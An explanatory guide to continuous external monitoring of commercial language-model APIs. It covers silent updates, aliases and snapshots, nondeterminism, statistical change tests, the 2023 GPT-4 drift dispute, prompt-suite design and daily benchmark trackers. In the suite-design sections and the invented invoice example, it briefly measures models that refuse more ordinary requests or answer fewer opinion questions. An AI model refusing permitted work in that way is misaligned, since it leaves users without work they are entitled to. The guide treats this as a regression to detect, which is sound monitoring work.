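# Designing continuous external monitoring of commercial model APIs

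## What can change behind a model API, and what can an outsider see?

A model API (application programming interface) lets one company's software send text to a language model on another company's computers and receive a reply. Developers build products on these services, researchers run experiments on them, and regulators may assess a model once and then assume that the service has stayed the same. But the provider hosts the model and everything around it, and can change any part at any time. Continuous external monitoring means sending test requests to the service at regular intervals, without the provider's help, to detect changes in its behaviour.

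A monitor watches an *endpoint*, which is an address where one provider serves one named model. Many models are open-weight, meaning anyone may download and run them, so several *inference hosts* (companies that serve models made by others) may offer the same one. Each host's version counts as a separate endpoint because it can change when the others don't. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) tracked Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct across hosts in November 2025. Nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint detected a change, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's maker, detected none.

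Providers announce some changes but not others. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a *silent update* as a change in behaviour or in the system that the provider does not publicly link to a named version and an effective date.

### What a request contains and what comes back

*Your First API Call*, a guide from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, includes a sample program that connects to the company's address with a secret key and sends only a model name, a list of messages and a few settings. One message is the system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", and another contains the user's text. The settings turn on "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and specify how much effort goes into it.

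Callers can usually also cap the length of a reply in tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's cap covers reasoning tokens as well as visible ones. If a model starts reasoning for longer, it can therefore hit an unchanged cap before it finishes its answer, and a test that scores only the answer will record a failure.

The reply contains the text and a code for why the model stopped. OpenAI has separate codes for a natural end, the length cap, a call to an outside tool and content that a filter removed. Many replies also include a model name. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the provider fills in this field itself, and they found no public way to check it against the weights, system prompt and filters actually in use.

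### Aliases and snapshots

A *snapshot* is a model name meant to refer to one fixed version. An *alias* is a name whose underlying version may change. `deepseek-chat` was an alias, and DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten releases under it in nineteen months.

| Date | Model behind `deepseek-chat` | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Instruction following (IFEval) up from 63.9% to 77.6% |
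| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Mathematics (MATH) up from 55.0% to 71.0% |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Chat and coding models merged into one |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Mathematics (MATH-500) up from 74.8% to 82.8% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New model, API unchanged |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Competition mathematics (AIME) up from 39.6 to 59.4; new writing style |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model with a thinking and a non-thinking mode |
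| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | No figures given |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | No figures given |

The gaps between releases ran from seven days to five months. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name `deepseek-chat` at another model, V4-Flash, and said it would discontinue the name on 24 July 2026. DeepSeek published a version and a date for each change, so the updates were not strictly silent. But a program that called `deepseek-chat` throughout could have kept running unedited while the model behind it changed ten times. Monitor designers can use this history to test a detection method against known, dated changes.

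A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias that can be pointed at a different model. The name `deepseek-v4-flash` seems to denote a version, yet DeepSeek put a retrained model behind it on 31 July 2026 and on 10 September routed it to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. `claude-sonnet-4-6` has no date and resembles an alias. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Model IDs and versioning*, it is a fixed snapshot, whereas the older `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated version. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes `chat-latest` as a name whose snapshot the company will update regularly. Abraham and Bucknall found a full list of what each alias currently stands for at only two of nine developers.

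### The layers under a constant name

Even a true snapshot fixes only part of the system that produces a reply. That system has several components, and the provider can change most of them separately.

**Weights** are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model. The July 2026 update to `deepseek-v4-flash` changed only the last stage of training and kept the same architecture and size. Smaller fixes can also change behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in the component GPT-5.4 uses to read images, kept the model's name, and noted that some uses might improve.

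**Quantization.** A host can store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing time, but this may affect the answers. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision for each model. It served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the MXFP4 format, while Groq served the same model without disclosing the precision.

**System prompt.** A provider may add its own instructions to the caller's. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents from 2025 in which users of Grok, the chatbot on X, received a version with an altered system prompt. The company behind Grok blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

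**Safety classifiers** are separate programs that screen requests and replies. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service turns on content filters by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services.

Routing software decides which machine, and sometimes which model, handles a request. Chauvin and colleagues say some providers may switch to lighter models at busy times. They give no confirmed case, and confirming one would be hard because no provider in Abraham and Bucknall's sample disclosed the route in its API responses.

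**Reasoning budget.** When a caller leaves out the effort setting, the provider's default applies, which OpenAI set to "medium" for GPT-5.5. A monitor can avoid depending on the default by always sending an explicit value, but the provider still decides how much reasoning the model does at a setting like "high".

**Inference software and hardware.** In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its serving software, not the model's weights. In December 2025, a monitoring system built by Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

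A finished product wraps the model in a **harness**, which is software that adds a system prompt, tools, and rules for what enters the model's context. DeepSeek's app adds web search, file reading and safety checks, and the July update to V4-Flash reached the API but not the app, so test results from one may not hold for the other. In November 2026 DeepSeek moved part of the harness into the API by offering the app's search and file functions there. The service handles the tool calls and assembles the context for these functions, so callers who use them hand over a part of the harness that they could previously inspect.

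An outsider can directly observe little of this. Callers know the settings they send and any harness they wrote. They can time the replies and read what the provider publishes. A stop code for filtered content shows that a filter acted, but not whether its rules are new. The weights, the provider's own system prompt and the routing stay hidden, so Abraham and Bucknall left them out of their measurements. In their sample, the host Replicate comes closest to an exception. It labels each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and keeps older deployments available, but a caller still relies on Replicate to run the deployment that the hash identifies.

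Anthropic guarantees that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, but it says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. According to its documentation, if a stable ID starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. An outsider sees only different replies, whether the cause is such an update or a swapped model. Chauvin and colleagues therefore count any systematic difference as a change, without trying to distinguish between causes.

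### Why identical requests get different replies

An endpoint's replies to the same request differ even when nothing has changed, so an outsider can't monitor it simply by comparing one day's reply with the next day's.

Much of the variation is deliberate. At each step a model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the system draws the next token at random according to them:

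$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the first token's probability is 73% at $T=1$ and 88% at $T=0.5$, and it approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero. The formula is undefined at $T=0$, so by convention "temperature zero" means always taking the token with the highest logit.

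A *log probability*, or logprob, is the logarithm of a token's probability at $T=1$. In the example, the logprobs are about −0.31 and −1.31. Logprobs contain much more information than the text. If an update lowered the first token's probability from 73% to 70%, detecting the shift from the text alone would take thousands of sampled replies, but the logprob would change immediately. Not every API provides them. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned logprobs on request, and then only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

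The same request can produce different text even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the main reason to the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, but subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest order of addition depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The same request can therefore produce slightly different logits at different moments. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the text diverges from that point.

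Thinking Machines argues that a server produces exactly the same output when it receives exactly the same set of requests twice. The unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, previously a common explanation for varying outputs, would therefore play no part in ordinary inference. But an individual user cannot control what requests other users send.

The company measured the effect by asking the open-weight model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used modified software that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

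This result comes from one prompt and one model, and the point of divergence will vary. Still, it suggests that short replies are easier to compare than long ones, and that a monitor that flags any difference in the text would raise alarms constantly. Preventing the divergence also slows the software. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the best modified version took 42, so a commercial provider has little reason to adopt the modified version unless asked.

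Besides batch size, hardware can cause unintended variation, since successive requests may land on different processors. The logprobs that Chauvin and colleagues collected from GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025 fluctuated around an average, although the prompt was always the single letter "x". Some providers no longer offer temperature zero. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, so a monitor of that model has to work with sampled replies.

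### Comparing two samples

Because individual replies vary, a monitor has to compare groups of them. It collects one sample of replies and another later, then uses a two-sample test to check whether both could plausibly come from the same source. The test starts from the *null hypothesis* that nothing has changed and any difference between the samples is due to chance.

Suppose a monitor sends one prompt 100 times on a Monday and 100 times a week later, and a certain phrase appears in 1 of the first 100 replies and 9 of the second 100. If nothing has changed, the dates on the replies are interchangeable, so the monitor can pool all 200, shuffle them, split them into two new groups of 100 and count how many of the ten replies with the phrase land in each. Over many shuffles, a split of 9 to 1 or more uneven, in either direction, occurs about 1.8% of the time. This is the *p-value*, the probability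 of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis (that nothing has changed) holds. Leshin et al. and Chauvin et al. both obtain their p-values by shuffling in this way, with more elaborate measures of difference.

The operator chooses in advance how small a p-value must be to count as a change. The example triggers a report at a threshold of 5% but not at 1%. A looser threshold produces more *false alarms*, which are reports of a change when nothing has changed. At 5%, about one in twenty comparisons on an unchanged endpoint gives a false alarm. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but more *missed changes*. Only larger samples or better-chosen prompts reduce missed changes without adding false alarms.

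A p-value of 0.018 does not mean there is a 1.8% chance that the endpoint is unchanged. It also does not measure the size of the change, since with enough replies even a trivial shift yields a tiny p-value. The absence of an alarm is limited evidence that nothing has changed, because a monitor tries only a handful of prompts. Under the definition that Chauvin and colleagues adopt, two services are equivalent only if their replies follow the same distribution for every possible prompt. Server load can also make a sample from a busy afternoon differ from one taken on a quiet night, even if the provider has changed nothing.

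### Change and degradation

In monitoring, a *change* is any lasting shift in the distribution of an endpoint's outputs, and a *degradation* is a change that makes the model worse at something users need. DeepSeek reported most of the `deepseek-chat` releases as improvements, based on its own figures. A good detector should still have flagged these changes, but its alarm would not have been evidence that the model had got worse.

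A release that raises average scores can still be worse for some users. DeepSeek reported that V3-0324 was better at mathematics and wrote in a style closer to that of its reasoning model, R1. A customer whose product depended on the earlier style may have found the new release worse.

Showing that an endpoint has changed requires different evidence from showing that it has degraded. A monitor can detect a change by comparing new replies only with the endpoint's own earlier ones, so it needs no correct answers, and the prompt can be as trivial as the letter "x". To show degradation, someone has to decide which tasks matter, establish what a good answer to each would be, and run enough of them to distinguish a real drop in the score from chance.

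## Which tasks belong in a fixed prompt suite?

A *fixed prompt suite* is a set of prompts, settings and scoring rules that an operator runs repeatedly without changing. Because the rules define a good reply to each prompt, the suite can provide evidence that a model has got worse, not only that it has changed. But what a falling score means depends on how the operator chose the prompts and rules, as a dispute over a 2023 study showed.

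### The March and June versions of GPT-4

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used the API with a temperature of 0.1 and the default system prompt. The table shows the share of items that met each task's criterion in March and in June. Where the paper's text and charts differ by about a percentage point, the table uses the figures from the charts.

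| Task | Items | Criterion | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number | 1,000 | Correct | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | 500 | Correct | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Answers directly | 21.0% → 5.0% | 2.0% → 8.0% |
| Opinion poll questions | 1,506 | Gives an opinion | 97.6% → 23.4% | 94.3% → 96.7% |
| Multi-step questions, using Wikipedia | 7,405 | Exact match | 1.2% → 37.8% | 22.8% → 14.0% |
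| Easy programming problems | 50 | Passes tests as returned | 52.0% → 10.0% | 22.0% → 2.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | 340 | Correct | 86.6% → 82.1% | 54.3% → 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles | 467 | Exact match | 24.6% → 27.2% | 10.9% → 14.3% |

A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1.

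For each task, the researchers also recorded reply length and *mismatch*, the share of items on which the two versions gave different final answers.

OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, so the study compared two models known to be different and didn't catch a silent update. Later work sometimes blurs this distinction; for example, *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites GPT-4's decline on the programming problems as drift that happened "without any version change". The study does show how much two releases under one product name can differ, and how a suite responds to a known change.

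### A loss of ability or a new default answer?

The first version of the paper, published in July 2023, reported a much larger fall on the prime-number task, with GPT-4's accuracy dropping from 97.6% to 2.4%. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, news outlets ran headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in that version were prime. On such a test, a model scores 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They ran their own test on 500 composite numbers in the same range, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". A suite made up only of these numbers would have shown a large improvement over the same three months. They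 concluded that the default answer had changed and that none of the four models could tell primes from composites.

Chen and colleagues revised the paper on 1 August, adding 500 composites drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. The breakdown of answers that Chen and colleagues give in the final version makes it possible to split GPT-4's score in two:

| Version | Primes correct | Composites correct | All correct |
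|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version called nearly every number composite, so it did about as well as chance. The March version did much better, and this seems to contradict the critics only because the two sets of composites differed in difficulty. About two-thirds of the composites in this range are even or end in 5. Chen and colleagues note that the March version recognised such numbers, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. Both results fit a model that spotted the easy composites and guessed "prime" for most of the rest.

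The June version didn't even do that, probably because it had stopped reasoning in its replies. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but the model's average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. The fall was therefore about four times as large with the instruction as without it.

The two sides also disagreed about how good the March version's reasoning was. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that it would list a number's possible divisors and then assert that none worked, without trying any. Chen and colleagues checked eight replies by hand, judged the logic mostly sound and found that seven had the right conclusion. In some of the transcripts they published, the model tries the divisors one at a time and occasionally makes an arithmetic mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the line between checking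 a number and pretending to check it is unclear.

They also objected to the programming scores. The June version put Markdown formatting marks around its code although the prompt asked for code only, and the marks stopped the code from running. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues scored the replies again with the extra text removed, and GPT-4's score rose from 26 of the 50 problems in March (52%) to 35 in June (70%). Both results are useful, because a program that ran the replies directly would have broken in June, but a programmer who copied the code out might have found the new version better.

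Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which comes mainly from its long initial training, from its behaviour, which cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning can alter. They think the study shows changed behaviour and no loss of capability. They add that users can be affected in much the same way as if capability had been lost, since a prompt that used to work may stop working. Zou largely agreed that the results don't support a general verdict, telling Scientific American that it is very difficult to say whether either model is getting better or worse overall.

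A monitor observes only behaviour under its own prompts and settings. If a score falls, the operator can reasonably say that the endpoint now does worse on these prompts. To say that the model has lost an ability, the operator would need to find the same fall with other wordings.

### Choosing the items

If a question has two possible answers, each should be correct for half of the items, and the suite should report the two halves separately. Counting tasks need balanced answers too. When asked how many happy numbers there were in a short interval, the June version of GPT-4 usually answered one. The true count was never above four, so this answer would often have been right by luck, and the model's 35.2% accuracy probably overstates its ability to count.

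A suite should also pair requests that the model ought to refuse with similar-looking ones that it ought to answer. The 100 sensitive questions were all ones that a model is not supposed to answer directly, so a model that refused every request would have looked perfectly safe. The opinion poll showed that GPT-4 also became far less willing to answer poll questions.

**Prefer items of middling difficulty.** A score can't fall on an item that the model never solves, and it can't rise on one that the model always solves. A simple model from educational testing, the Rasch model, shows how much information is lost near these extremes. It gives the probability $p$ of a correct answer in terms of the model's ability $a$ and the item's difficulty $d$:

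$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

If a model solves an item with probability $p$, a small drop $\delta$ in its ability lowers its expected score on that item by about $p(1-p)\delta$. This is $0.25\delta$ for an item the model solves half the time, but only about $0.05\delta$ at 95% and $0.01\delta$ at 99%. Results on very easy and very hard items also vary less from run to run, which partly offsets the smaller change in score, but the number of runs needed to detect a given drop in ability is still proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$. An item at 95% needs about five times as many runs as one at 50%, and an item at 99% needs about 25 times as many.

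The operator can find suitable items by running a large pool of candidates several times and keeping those that the model solves in, say, 30% to 80% of runs. Some items will land in that band by luck, so the operator should run the selected items again and use the new scores as the baseline instead of those from the first runs. Items with a wrong answer key can look like very hard ones, so someone should check by hand the items that the model never solves (the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro has had trouble with faulty items). A few very easy items are still worth keeping, because a failure on them suggests a serious fault, such as corrupted text.

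A fixed suite should include prompts that combine instructions, because testing each instruction alone can miss a decline. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to do small formatting tasks, such as adding a comma to each word or removing quotation marks. Between March and June, its success rate on single instructions changed by at most four points, but it fell by 24 points when a prompt asked it to both remove quotation marks and add commas.

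No suite can cover everything a model does, so the operator should begin with the tasks that matter to its users. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small set of high-value cases that represent core workflows and past failures, with tests of facts, policy, privacy and bias. Answers to public exercises may be in the model's training data, so Chen and colleagues used the 50 newest easy problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site.

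### Scoring the replies

A single right-or-wrong mark combines several things that can change independently, such as correctness and formatting. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 in one test to answer yes or no in square brackets. The share of replies that followed the instruction fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version still used the brackets but capitalized the first letter of the word. Better formatting may also explain part of the rise from 1.2% to 37.8% on the multi-step questions. The researchers ran those questions through an agent built with LangChain, a software framework that expected replies in a particular format. The March version of GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but put it in the wrong format, and the agent recorded an error.

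A suite should record at least four results for each reply:

- *ability*, meaning whether the answer is correct once a lenient program has extracted it from the text;
- *format*, meaning whether the reply could go straight into the software that needs it;
- *refusal*, meaning whether the model declined to answer;
- *style*, such as the length of the reply and whether it includes an explanation.

Replies that hit the length cap need their own result code. In June, GPT-3.5 wrote longer reasoning about happy numbers and sometimes ran out of tokens before answering.

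The operator should also keep the result of every item, because gains and losses can cancel out in the total score. About 95 of GPT-3.5's 340 answers on the medical exam changed between March and June, while its score moved by less than a point. *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023) also found that overall performance stayed about the same between two January 2023 versions of ChatGPT, while the grades for individual questions changed.

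*RADE* (2026), a framework for operating language-model systems safely, applies this idea to the type of outcome. Its statistic is the probability that two consecutive versions of a system treat a request differently, for example because one answers it and the other declines it or passes it to a person. An operator can estimate this as the share of items in the suite whose type of outcome changes. The framework uses the statistic to find requests that someone should inspect and doesn't treat a value above zero as a failure, since the new outcomes may be better. The statistic doesn't detect changes in the content of an answer, so it supplements the other scores.

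Some of a hosted model's answers will change between runs even when the version stays the same. Chen and colleagues measured this by running the opinion poll twice on each version of GPT-3.5. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of answers differed between March and June. Without the repeat runs, a reader could not tell how much of the 27% was due to chance.

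Code should score replies wherever possible, by comparing an answer with a key, running unit tests or checking that a reply is valid JSON (a standard format for structured data). Requiring whole replies to match exactly is too strict. The regulated-software framework instead checks whether a reply breaks a constraint, for example by adding a factual error or leaking private data.

Some qualities, such as helpfulness, are hard to score this way, so operators often ask another language model to grade them. A change in the grader can then look like a change in the endpoint. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American, describes applications that start misbehaving after an unannounced change of model, and a monitor with a hosted grader is one such application. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Zhu calls this measurement drift and distinguishes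 it from interface failures and real losses of quality. Zhu also finds that changing the grader's prompt can change the conclusions. A safer grader is an open-weight model that the operator runs on its own machines, with fixed weights, software and instructions. If the operator has to replace it, the new grader should rescore the stored replies before anyone compares old and new scores.

### Freezing the suite and replacing items

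Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argue that ordinary software testing does not carry over directly to model APIs, because a correct reply may be defined in several ways, small changes of wording can alter the result, and the same request can produce different replies. The operator therefore has to fix the exact text of each prompt, the system prompt, the temperature, the reasoning effort, the length cap and the number of runs. It also helps to ask some questions in two wordings, because the step-by-step instruction mattered so much in 2023. If only one wording shows a drop, the model may have started to respond differently to that instruction.

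Keeping the full replies, not just the scores, lets others check the results. Narayanan and Kapoor could examine GPT-4's reasoning because Chen and colleagues had published its replies, and the code could be rescored without new requests to a model that might have changed since.

A frozen suite still ages. Correct answers go out of date, items turn out to be faulty, newer models solve nearly all of them, and published questions find their way into training data. But if an operator swaps ten easy items for ten hard ones, the score falls on an endpoint that has not changed. *RADE* proposes testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. A monitor could apply this as follows:

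1. Before the series starts, publish the grounds for retiring an item, such as a wrong key or a success rate above 95% for three months. Without such a rule, an operator could drop the items that give inconvenient results.
2. Choose replacements of the same type and similar difficulty, and run the old and new suites together for several weeks.
3. Give the new suite its own version number and plot it as a separate line.
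4. For comparisons across the switch, use only the items that both versions contain.

If the endpoint changes during the overlap, both lines should move. A change in the new suite alone points to its items.

### API or product?

A suite can test the raw API, a finished product such as a chatbot, or both. The API is easier to test because the operator can write the system prompt, choose the settings and automate the requests. Chat products offer much less control. *Test Before You Deploy* describes an experiment on Anthropic's web interface in which the researchers had to collect replies by hand and identify each version by its visible name and the time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, also calls research through chat interfaces difficult and costly.

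But most people use a product rather than the API, and results from the API may not apply to it, as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) concludes. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which deals with health advice, explains that GPT-5.3 may answer the same question differently in ChatGPT because of system instructions and memories of earlier chats. ChatGPT's dedicated health service also uses health-specific training and can draw on a user's medical records, features that no API test can reproduce.

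*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) provides the clearest example of API and web results diverging. It scores how strongly models endorse pseudo-scientific claims, with higher scores for stronger endorsement. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. Three months later, the API score was still about 75, but the web score was close to zero. A monitor that tested only the API would have missed this change. The API score isn't always the higher one. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web.

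Monitoring only the product would have caught the change in Grok but given little idea of where it came from. Monitoring the product and the API side by side narrows the possibilities. If only the product changes, the cause is most likely in the harness or in a model version that only the product uses. If both change at once, the cause is most likely in something they share, such as the weights or the serving software. If only the API changes, the provider may have updated it first, as DeepSeek did in July 2026.

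The choice depends on whom the monitor serves. A company that builds on an API should test that API with its own system prompt and tools. A consumer group should test the product through new accounts with no chat history, and use API tests as a cheaper comparison that it can run more often.

### Grouping tests by risk

Averages can hide a serious failure in one type of task. In the 2023 results, six of the eight tasks had answers that could be marked right or wrong. GPT-3.5's average score on those six rose from 31.7% to 34.9%, even though its share of working programs fell from 22% to 2%.

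Chishti and colleagues propose that a company using a model first write a "production contract" setting out how the model must behave. The company then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause and sets a threshold for each group. In their example of a coding assistant, at least 95% of database functions must pass their tests, every JSON reply must be valid, and no code may contain a security violation. A breach in any group leads to a review, whatever the overall score.

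The researchers ran 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. The prompts fell into three groups: authentication, input validation, and structured output. Authentication and database functions stayed stable, while the JSON tasks varied most. For instance, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. They conclude that tests grouped by risk can reveal regressions that don't show up in overall scores.

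The experiment only illustrates this claim. The paper gives no pass rates, overall or by group, so readers can't see what an overall score would have hidden. Most comparisons are also between different named models, some small and some large. The only sign of a silent update is a database function from Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test the next. The researchers suspect a change in infrastructure, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so the failure could be due to chance. The stronger argument for grouping is that an average can hide changes within groups, as the GPT-3.5 figures show.

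### A small example suite

Suppose a company uses an endpoint to check suppliers' invoices, extract their details as JSON and answer questions from staff. The company runs each of the 60 items in its suite five times, for a total of 300 requests.

In 20 items, the model must say whether the total on an invoice matches the sum of its lines. The total is correct in ten and slightly off in the other ten. A program generates the invoices, so the company can adjust the difficulty by adding lines and produce replacements of the same kind. In another 20 items, the model must return a supplier's name, the date and the amount due as JSON with no other text. The last 20 are requests about fraud. The model should answer ten (how to spot a forged invoice) and refuse ten (how to forge one). Code scores the first 40 items, and a frozen grader classifies each of the last 20 replies as a refusal or not.

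These invented results compare a baseline week with a later one:

| Group | Runs | Baseline correct | Later correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice total matches | 50 | 30 | 45 |
| Invoice total does not match | 50 | 32 | 17 |
| Details extracted, ignoring extra text | 100 | 70 | 71 |
| Requests to answer | 50 | 42 | 35 |
| Requests to refuse | 50 | 41 | 48 |
| **All** | **300** | **215** | **216** |

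The overall score has barely changed, from 71.7% to 72.0%, but the results by group suggest that the model now refuses more requests of both kinds and is more inclined to say that an invoice is correct. The separate format score shows that the number of extraction replies containing only valid JSON has dropped from 98 to 62 out of 100.

The model reads invoices as well as before, and a few lines of code to strip out the extra text would fix the format. If the company had counted an extraction as correct only when its format was also right, the overall score might have fallen to about 63%, and the model would have seemed worse at reading invoices.

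The invoice check is more worrying, although the model still gets 62 of 100 right. It used to miss 18 of the 50 incorrect totals and now misses 33. This is a degradation for a company that relies on the check to catch overcharging, even if the model is no worse at arithmetic.

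## How large a drop can a daily benchmark detect?

A *daily benchmark tracker* runs a fixed, scored benchmark on an endpoint or product every day and publishes the results as a chart. Scores sometimes dip by chance, but readers may take any dip as a sign that the model has got worse. The smallest drop that a tracker can distinguish from chance depends mainly on how many tasks it runs and how accurately its operator knows the earlier score.

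### What the trackers run

MarginLab, a company that studies coding assistants, tests Anthropic's Claude Code every day on tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). In each task, the assistant receives a software project and must add a feature or fix a problem. It succeeds if its code passes hidden tests without breaking what already worked.

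The tracker described in the news article *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* runs 50 tasks a day and combines the results by week and by month. It also records tokens, cost, running time and the number of tool calls. These measurements can show a change that doesn't affect the pass rate, such as the assistant taking twice as many steps to solve the same tasks.

MarginLab built the tracker after Anthropic published a report in September 2025 on faults that had degraded Claude. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying that it has no ties to model developers and always tests the latest Claude Code release with the best available model. A coding assistant is a model plus a harness, as MarginLab's *The State of AI Coding Assistants* stresses, so a drop in the score could come from either.

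*Did They Nerf Claude?* uses a different kind of task. Twice a day, it gives Claude models 50 expert-level science questions from the benchmark GPQA Diamond, also through Claude Code on an ordinary subscription. The operator has removed 27 results. Six came from early runs with 200 questions, and 21 came from runs that hit the subscription's weekly cap or failed partway through. Removing the incomplete runs is sensible, because missing answers would otherwise count as wrong. But if the service tends to fail when it is also performing badly, the record will omit some of the worst days.

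DailyBench ran HELM Lite, a collection of general tests from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), four times a day on each of five models. Several runs a day can show whether scores vary with the time of day. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) uses one random selection of worked examples in its prompts, where the earlier version of HELM averaged over three, and CRFM accepts that individual results vary more as a result. This matters less for tracking a model over time than for ranking models, because if the prompts contain the same examples every day, any advantage or handicap they give the model is also present every day. CRFM put the HELM software into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026 (Stanford CRFM, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*), so it is now a less attractive basis for a new tracker.

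MarginLab also tracks Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* is the longest comparison of the two products. It plots daily SWE-Bench Pro results for both and sets a separate baseline for each model version.

### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose an assistant passes each task with probability $p$. One run counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and its variance is $p(1-p)$. If the runs are independent, the average of $n$ of them has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of this is the *standard error*, which is the typical distance between the observed pass rate and the true one:

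$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 tasks and a true rate of 56%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44 / 50} = 0.070$, or seven percentage points. About 95% of observed scores fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 13.8 points, of the true rate. An assistant that never changes will therefore score between about 42% and 70% on most days, and outside that range on about one day in twenty.

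The band narrows with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many runs. One week of runs (350 in total) gives a band of ±5.2 points, and four weeks (1,400 in total) give ±2.6 points.

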